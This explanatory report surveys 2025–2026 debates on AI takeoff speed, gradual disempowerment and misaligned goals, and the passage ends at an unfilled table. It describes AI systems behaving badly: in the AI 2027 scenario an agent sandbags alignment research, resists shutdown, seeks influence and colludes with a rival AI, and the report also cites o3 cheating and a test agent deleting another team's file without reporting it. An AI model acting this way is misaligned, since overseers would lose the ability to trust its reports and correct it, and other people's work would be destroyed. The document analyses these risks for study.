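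Defence can also cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for almost nothing, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. People have had thousands of years to develop those defences, but they might have very little time to develop defences against a technology a few orders of magnitude more damaging.

The history of nuclear weapons supports either side. The bomb surprised Leahy, but no country has used one in war since 1945. Nielsen also notes that someone in 5000 BC who was told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have predicted ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law and democracy. This is a good reason not to assume the worst, but those institutions took thousands of years to develop, so they are weak evidence that people could do something similar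 in ten years.

### Could alignment research make things worse?

Nielsen's most controversial claim in the essay is that alignment research can bring the danger closer. His main example is training a model on human ratings of its answers, a method that Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history, which helped start a race to build stronger systems.

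Nielsen doesn't want anyone to build unaligned AI. He compares alignment to arm strength in a swimmer, who needs it but won't reach the Olympics by lifting weights all day. Companies will pay for alignment because people won't buy products that misbehave, so he thinks anyone choosing what to work on should nearly always pick something the market neglects, such as governance, broader defences, or a pause or slowdown.

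The example shows that alignment research can have great commercial value, but not how much it sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Companies had a strong incentive to make chatbots polite, and they might soon have found another way to do it. The market also rewards fixing faults that customers notice, such as rudeness, much more than finding ones they wouldn't, such as a system behaving well in order to gain influence later. A company under pressure to release its next model could easily spend too little on looking for that kind of hidden fault, so Nielsen's advice seems better for work that improves products than for work on hidden objectives.

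Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, objected that if one superintelligence is going to dominate the world, then aligning it is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment is still only part of making AI safe, and that companies will supply plenty of it. He added that alignment work had probably made such an outcome less likely but brought it closer in time, and he admitted that the issue was complicated.

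Another reader suggested aligning AI with a rule against developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. People have sometimes seen such dangers well in advance. For example, the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came before the discovery of fission. An AI that followed this rule wouldn't cause the harm itself, but Nielsen worries that somebody else would build an AI without the rule. Another reader argued that governance and defences only buy time, while an aligned superintelligence might protect people permanently. This could work if the superintelligence were strong enough to stop everyone else, but governments would have good reason to oppose a system with that much power.

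A simpler reply is that AI could defeat humanity without any new weapon. If AI systems ran the robots and infrastructure that people depend on, they could together cut off food and power. The danger would then depend heavily on whether people could control the systems, and alignment research would reduce it directly.

### When institutions no longer need people

A catastrophe might not require a destructive invention. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' dependence on human work and thought matters at least as much. The systems have always had that dependence, so nobody has seen how they behave without it.

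In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and they can pay for it because others want their work. If AI does nearly all this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. People might still live well on state payments or income from shares, while AI systems made most of the economy's decisions. In a worse case, firms run by AI would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

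Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even selfish rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. AI could reduce that dependence much further by replacing soldiers who might refuse to put down a protest and officials who might resign.

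Something similar has limited the harm ideas can do, because an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems create ideas and pass them to one another, an ideology could spread even if it was disastrous for people. A small example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

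Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can make one another worse as well as correct one another. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate economic problem, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax.

### Pace, or society's own objectives?

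All of this could happen while every AI system followed its instructions. Christiano's "What failure looks like" had described institutions drifting away from what people want, mainly because AI would be better at improving what people can measure. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions would lose a reason to look after people. OpenAI said in 2026 that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control.

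In a made-up example, a government cares only about revenue. Educating a citizen costs 30 units and raises their lifetime taxes from 40 to 100. The government gains 60 units for its 30, so it builds schools. Then AI takes over most work, and education raises a citizen's lifetime taxes only from 2 to 5, so the government closes the schools. Its objective had always left out citizens' welfare, but this misspecification did little harm while their welfare helped produce revenue.

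This resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. People's welfare is safe as long as it serves the institution's goals, but the theorem's conclusion becomes relevant once welfare only uses up resources. So the basic fault is in society's objectives, and it could cause the same outcome over five years or fifty. Rapid progress makes that fault harder to repair. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than regulation can adapt, and culture to change faster than people can learn to recognise harmful new ideas.

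If automation continued and nobody changed the institutions, a slower pace would only postpone the danger. But it would give people more time to demand changes while the economy still needs them, which is when they have the most power to do so. In the example, citizens could use their votes and the threat of strikes to make schooling a constitutional right before AI took over the work. Norway is an encouraging precedent, since it was already a stable democracy when it discovered its oil and has remained one. But its citizens still do most of the country's work, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need its citizens at all.

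Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. Companies have more reason to get around a limit when it reduces their profits more, and countries that adopt strict limits could fall behind those that don't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the overall loss of human influence.

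Gradual change can also be fast. The paper quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually hand over control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption could be wrong, because mass unemployment might bring down governments, disrupt the supply of chips or lead voters to ban some uses of AI long before people had lost their influence. Such a crisis could give people another chance to change course, but it could also hand power to whoever already controlled an automated army.

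### A century of progress in a decade

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in technology, but other researchers think one is likely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI would probably drive at least a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, starting soon after AI could do as much research as all human researchers combined. They didn't claim that this would be worse than ordinary progress, but they thought people would struggle to make good decisions at that speed.

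Their estimate starts with how fast AI's research effort could grow.

| | Yearly growth, early 2025 | Conservative case after AI matches human research |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power for the largest training runs** | 4.5 times | None |
| **Efficiency of training methods** | 3 times | 2.5 times |
| **Computing power for running AI** | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| **AI research effort** | At least 25 times | 5 times |

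Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Even in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI research effort would grow about ten million-fold in a decade. This case doesn't require AI to speed up its own improvement, though they considered that roughly as likely as not.

Ten million times the effort doesn't produce ten million times the progress. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and they tend to make the easiest discoveries first. The model allows for both effects:

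growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. A hundred times the effort produces only about 32 times the growth, because some of the work is duplicated. Each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth from a given amount of effort by a factor of more than five.

To fit a century of progress into a decade, technology has to advance ten times as fast. Effort must immediately rise to about 21.5 times its present level (10^(1/0.75)), then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times. The conservative case far exceeds this and would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress.

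Research also needs laboratories and experiments, which AI can't multiply as quickly as thinking. If thinking supplies 70% of the input to research and the physical part doesn't grow at all, the same method implies that thinking would have to grow roughly 7,400-fold, which is still far less than ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could choose better experiments, reuse old data and make rapid progress in fields such as mathematics that need few experiments.

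A footnote in the paper describes a less favourable model, in which most research has to wait for earlier results. Each tenfold rise in effort then adds only about 2.6 percentage points to the yearly growth of technology, which starts at 1.5%. A ten million-fold rise brings growth to 19.6%, above the 15% needed, but only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, the decade produces about 70 years' worth of progress, and less if ideas also become harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a century is no longer clear in this model. How much research can happen in parallel therefore matters more than exactly how fast AI grows. Even 70 years of progress in ten would be extremely fast.

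### Decisions that could not wait

Human thought, elections and treaty negotiations would speed up much less than technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

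Some people think this wouldn't matter if superintelligence were aligned, because it could solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many things can wait. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find, and they see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology. But some problems could arrive before AI can help with them. A group of people could use moderately advanced AI to seize a government, and a later superintelligence that obeyed the group wouldn't remove them from power.

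Other preparations take time that AI can't easily shorten. Officials need to learn how to use AI advice and when to trust it, and voters may have to wait years to replace a reckless leader. Early rules can also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one had stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. They also wanted people to decide in advance how AI should act when instructions conflict, such as when a president's order might violate the constitution.

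An agreement to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning all 100 units of the world's new resources and its rival has a 20% chance. As in the earlier example about experiences, the value of resources to whoever has them is the square root of the amount, so all 100 units are worth 10. The race is then worth 8 to the leader on average and 2 to the rival. If they agree to split the resources 80 to 20, the leader gets a value of 8.9 and the rival 4.5, so both gain. But once the leader has won, sharing would reduce the value it gets from 10 to 8.9, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree. The two sides would also need a way to make the winner keep its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider very difficult.

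They suggest several ways to slow the fastest period of change. A leading country could build a large enough lead to take its time, and governments could require safety tests before companies release new systems. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If developers found more of the possible software improvements now, fewer would be left for AI to discover all at once. This might make the later changes easier to manage, but people would have less time to prepare before the explosion began.

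Slower progress would help more with these dangers than with a black ball that nobody can ever guard against, because many of them arise when people have too little time to decide. If a century's worth of inventions took a century to arrive, governments could negotiate treaties and correct some of their mistakes. They could still choose badly, as they sometimes did in the past century, and a small group could still seize power with AI that followed its instructions exactly. Slowing down also wouldn't guarantee that rivals agreed to share power in time, because the winner of a 20-year race might be obvious after two years.

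## 2025 to 2026: disagreement over how fast AI moves and how wrong its goals will be

MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that AI would soon do as much research as all human researchers combined, and Kulveit and colleagues showed how people could lose power even if AI did what it was told. Three accounts from 2025 disagree about whether either will happen. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes very fast progress that causes AI systems to develop the wrong goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals will be wrong at almost any speed of progress. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades and think people can control it by fairly ordinary means.

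### A story told month by month

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. The speed-up is given as a multiplier, so a multiplier of 3 means the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in three weeks without AI.

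| Date in the story | Best system | Speed of algorithmic progress | State of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early 2026** | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Often tells researchers what they want to hear |
| **January 2027** | Agent-2 | 3 times | Mostly as intended |
| **March 2027** | Agent-3 | 4 times | Tries to look good to the company, but doesn't plot against it |
| **June 2027** | Agent-3 | 10 times | The same |
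| **September 2027** | Agent-4 | 50 times | Works against the company |

These multipliers are much smaller than the amount of labour would suggest. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, the equivalent of 15 million researchers, each better than any human. Progress is only 50 times faster because the copies share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. So when algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

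To date each milestone, the AI Futures Project estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it, then shortened that time to account for AI's help. For example, a step that would take people eight years takes about four months at 25 times the speed. In the story, AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027, and superintelligence arrives in December. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought that year's changes could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

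A multiplier also measures only the speed of research, not how much is left to discover. If ordinary research would reach its limits in five years, AI that made it 100 times faster would reach the same limits in about 18 days.

### How the models' goals drift

In the story, OpenBrain writes down the goals and rules it wants its models to follow, but it can't check whether a model has adopted them or only behaves as if it had. Each model first learns to predict text, which gives it a fairly good grasp of ideas such as honesty. OpenBrain then trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works at first.

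The trouble comes from further training on long, difficult tasks, which rewards success and can punish a lie only if the graders notice it. Agent-3 learns to be honest about things they can check, like the results of well-defined machine learning tasks, and to say whatever sounds good about everything else. Useful habits also turn into goals. A model might start gathering information and resources because they help it serve its users. Working through that reason every time uses computation, so training gradually removes the reason and leaves the habit. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down, and with almost no concern for people.

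Speed makes these faults harder to catch. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so they leave most of the checking to weaker AI systems. Agent-4 secretly underperforms on alignment research that might expose it. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some of this work. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. This evidence is not conclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

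A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. Both governments come to depend on AI advice, and the American and Chinese systems make a secret deal. In 2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

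In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain eventually goes back to a less capable model. According to *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which also has the wrong goals but reasons in English that people can read, so the company can use it for research without trusting it. AI does most of the work on safer successors, work that would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. People stay in control, although a small committee holds most of the power, and superintelligence still arrives in 2028.

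The short delay in this ending helps because researchers use it to replace a system that has the wrong goals. The AI Futures Project didn't recommend either ending as a plan.

### The forecast moved away from 2027 and came back

Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people across the board, but they thought it would more likely than not happen later. A footnote to *AI 2027* gives their median dates, which ranged from 2028 to 2035. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed one could be.

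Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. But the best score on a standard test of software repair was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% they had predicted. By the time they published the review, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

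Their forecasts then shortened again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the real pace at 70 to 90% of the story's. They also recorded a clear miss, as they had seen no sign of the Chinese government starting to merge the country's AI research into a single effort, which happens in the story in mid-2026.

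The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They meant AI so good at research that a company would rather have it than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

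Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

This surprise is a good reason to take fast progress seriously, but also to be cautious about the new dates. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a forecast that can move by a year or more in a few months could easily move again.

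Lifland and colleagues called for the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development. In July, the project had already proposed a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano, who had once made the main case for a gradual takeoff, thought AI could potentially take over within 6 to 12 months and also wanted a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

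### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares make no forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this to an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that it will melt, but nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Their book and "The Problem", a briefing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, give much the same argument that training will produce the wrong goals by default:

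1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They understand the training process, but not what most of the billions of numbers it adjusts are doing.
2. Training on difficult tasks favours systems that keep working towards a result and find ways round obstacles, so sufficiently capable systems will behave as if they want things.
3. Many goals fit the same training, as in the coin-collecting game, and nothing reliably picks out the intended one.
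4. A more capable system will have options that it never had in training. Its actual goals and the intended ones can then call for very different actions.
5. Good behaviour in tests doesn't show that a system's goals are right, as Bostrom had warned.

They use evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but people use contraception and don't try to have as many descendants as possible. People also invented sucralose, which tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. Sweetness stopped being a good proxy for energy once people could make such sweeteners.

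The example clearly shows that selecting for a result doesn't have to produce a desire for that result. It is weaker evidence of how likely AI developers are to fail, because evolution had nothing like the control over training that Belrose described. Language models also start by learning from human writing, which in *AI 2027* gives early models roughly the right goals before later training distorts them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the goals would be right even at the start.

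All of this concerns objectives, yet they want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, partly because they know of no method that comes close to giving it the right goals and see no way to tell how long finding one would take. They also think people will get only one real attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair after it leaves. A careful company can't protect people just by holding back, because a single reckless project could kill everyone.

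The halt would therefore have to cover every country. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest requiring international monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than about eight of the best chips from 2024, and making it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods.

A made-up example shows why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a halt instead of a slower pace. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and it would take 30 years to learn how to give it the right goals. Halving the speed of progress would give people ten years, which is too few. If the work would take eight years, halving the speed would be enough. Someone can therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how training goes wrong but prefer a modest slowdown, if they are more optimistic about alignment research. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is more optimistic still, since AI helps to solve the problem within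 months. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people could trust AI with that work.

### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor think people who worry about pace often watch the wrong thing. They distinguish AI methods, such as a new kind of model, from applications, which are the products people build with them. Adoption comes later still, when people and organisations decide to use those products and change how they work, so quick progress in methods can take decades to affect society.

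Narayanan and Kapoor describe limits at each stage. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks. They also keep finding that a test they have just beaten measured less than they thought. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely heavily on these limits, though, and write that their argument would hold even if progress in methods could speed up without limit.

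The limits on applications are stronger. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle of practice and learning, but their development took more than two decades because engineers had to make each stage safe before expanding to the next. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, and some new knowledge requires experiments on people, which societies won't allow companies to increase rapidly.

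Adoption can be slower still. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Hospitals have particularly good reasons to be careful. One company's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests, partly because it considered whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

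### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that greater intelligence must lead to greater power. They expect capabilities to keep increasing, but think people can prevent AI systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, so they see no safe way to build a superintelligence without giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor favor audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They don't think a person should approve every decision, because that person would soon either slow the work down or approve decisions without checking them.

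They don't oppose alignment, but they think it is inherently limited as a defense against misuse. A model can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster when either asks for a persuasive email. Making it refuse would block honest users, while spam filters and better security at the receiving end would stop many fraudulent emails, whether a person or a model wrote them.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative danger they consider. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good argument about clumsy systems, but a weaker one about systems that behave well because they know people are testing them. They call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. But useful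 products can also succeed despite known faults. OpenAI released o3 even though it sometimes cheated on its tasks.

They favor resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm when something goes wrong. They reject nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few companies and governments. If thousands of products depend on one company's model, a single flaw can affect all of them.

They acknowledge that releasing models openly could make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously with such measures and being ready to change course. Other measures, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help in either case.

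### Reply and restatement

Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argued that adoption was already much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, partly because professionals such as doctors had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to introduce them.

A more important answer is in *AI 2027* itself, where OpenBrain keeps its best models for its own research and so doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to change. Limited computing power still slows it down, but most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come later, when superintelligence is already helping people get past them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect most risks to come from deploying AI rather than developing it. In the story, the two are hard to separate because the deployment that goes wrong is OpenBrain's internal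 use of Agent-4.

Members of both groups published a joint essay in November 2025 in which they agreed on more than their earlier work had suggested. They accepted that AI would no longer be a normal technology if it could do essentially everything people can. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure progress towards it. But they still think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capabilities. They believe many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that a superintelligence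 would overcome every obstacle. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't want to preserve every existing institution as it is.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want people to ask whether trials could be quicker and more efficient. This is sensible for medicine, but it is in slight tension with their argument for calm, because slow institutions are one reason they expect to have time to adapt. The more of these delays people remove, the more they will need the other protections that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

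### Where the predictions differ

| Question | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How will AI affect the speed of AI research?** | 50 times faster algorithmic progress by September 2027 | It could speed up greatly, but they give no date | Automation will probably increase gradually |
| **When will the wider economy be transformed?** | Within about a year of superintelligence | Perhaps not before a catastrophe | Over decades |
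| **Can AI far outperform trained people at politics and persuasion?** | Yes, although the story doesn't depend on it | Yes | Not at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests |
| **Will people discover dangerous goals in time?** | They will find only disputed warning signs | Probably not | Usually, because systems must first prove themselves on less important tasks |

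The disagreement over speed is partly settled. AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026, sooner than even the AI Futures Project had expected. But doubling the overall pace is still far below the peak in *AI 2027*, and it is compatible with a gradual increase in automation.

The next test is whether AI can do research when the results are hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected them. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cite preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 model matched human experts at judging which research to pursue, on tasks with checkable answers. The tasks were so different that these findings don't conflict. In *AI 2027*, AI overcomes this weakness between March and September 2027, so the story can soon be checked fairly clearly against events.

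There is less evidence about the wider economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, which shows that many customers were willing to pay for AI, but not how much they had reorganised their work. Twenty months is also too short to test a prediction about decades. The prediction about forecasting and persuasion is hard to score because Narayanan and Kapoor admit they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as overconfidence. Even a clear win for AI might therefore not show whether they were wrong.

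Small faults in AI systems' goals, such as o3's cheating, do little to decide between the three accounts, because all three allow for them. If a widely used system passed every test and then turned out to have been hiding its aims, that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. If systems grew more capable for years and their faults always appeared first in minor incidents, that would count against Yudkowsky and Soares, but not decisively. They could reply that no system had yet been strong enough to gain from hiding its goals, which makes their account much harder to refute than a story with dates.

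## 2026: measurements of pace and of faulty objectives

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which may have overstated Claude's role, but that alone wouldn't explain such a large rise in six months.

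The share of work that AI leads does not measure speed. Suppose people at a company lead 74 projects a month and Claude leads another 26 that nobody would otherwise have done. If all the projects are equally valuable, the company gets 35% more done. If people keep the important projects and each of Claude's is worth a tenth as much, the gain is 3.5%. Neither figure includes Claude's help with the projects that people lead.

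Leading a project also requires judging what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Estimates of the actual speed-up are more modest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and this estimate led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. The two estimates use different baselines, so comparing them doesn't show how much the pace changed in between. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated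 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

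A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on November 29, which The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, steady progress requires more research effort, and AI may be supplying it. The lab may also have sped up after it collected the data for its report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something looser than its researchers did.

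A straight line on a graph of AI capability also doesn't establish that progress is steady. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. For example, suppose a model's score on a test goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5% in successive years. The gain in points halves, which looks like a slowdown. The error rate also halves each year, which looks like steady progress. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones goes from 1 to 3 to 7, so it rises by more each year, which looks like acceleration.

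AI progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI was doing much less of the work then; The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* puts the AI-written share of Google's new code at only 25% in October 2024. People can therefore speed up progress with their own ideas, so faster progress alone doesn't show that recursive self-improvement has begun.

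### Why more code need not mean faster progress

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold. The gap is partly because extra code doesn't necessarily improve a program and somebody has to check it, and partly because research involves more than writing code.

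A hypothetical researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a week's work takes 64% of a week, so the researcher works about 1.6 times as fast. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the researcher works only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work takes as long as before.

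*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speed-up is smaller partly because engineering is only one kind of research labour, and better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If the share is 70%, an overall speed-up of 1.175 times means that algorithms are improving about 1.25 times as fast as they would without AI.

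Researchers used to measure AI's help more directly, by timing people on the same kinds of task with and without it. This has become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much a developer gets done.

The share of capability growth that comes from algorithms matters because AI can help improve an algorithm much faster than it can help build a data centre. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated this growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power behind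 Claude had typically been too high.

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 6 × 10^26 operations one year would take 10^26 the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a lower figure of three times a year, and 4.5 times a year for growth in the computing power used in the largest training runs. With computing power growing at that rate, algorithms supply 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale if their efficiency triples each year, and 54% if it rises sixfold. Their share is larger for a company whose training runs grow more slowly.

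Kaplan's account therefore makes it more plausible that AI research could accelerate itself, and that outsiders who judge progress by counting chips could miss the acceleration. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### How often agents cheat

The best public comparison of faulty behaviour in current models comes from Gray Swan, an AI security startup that launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For instance, one agent that had to free up space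 in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
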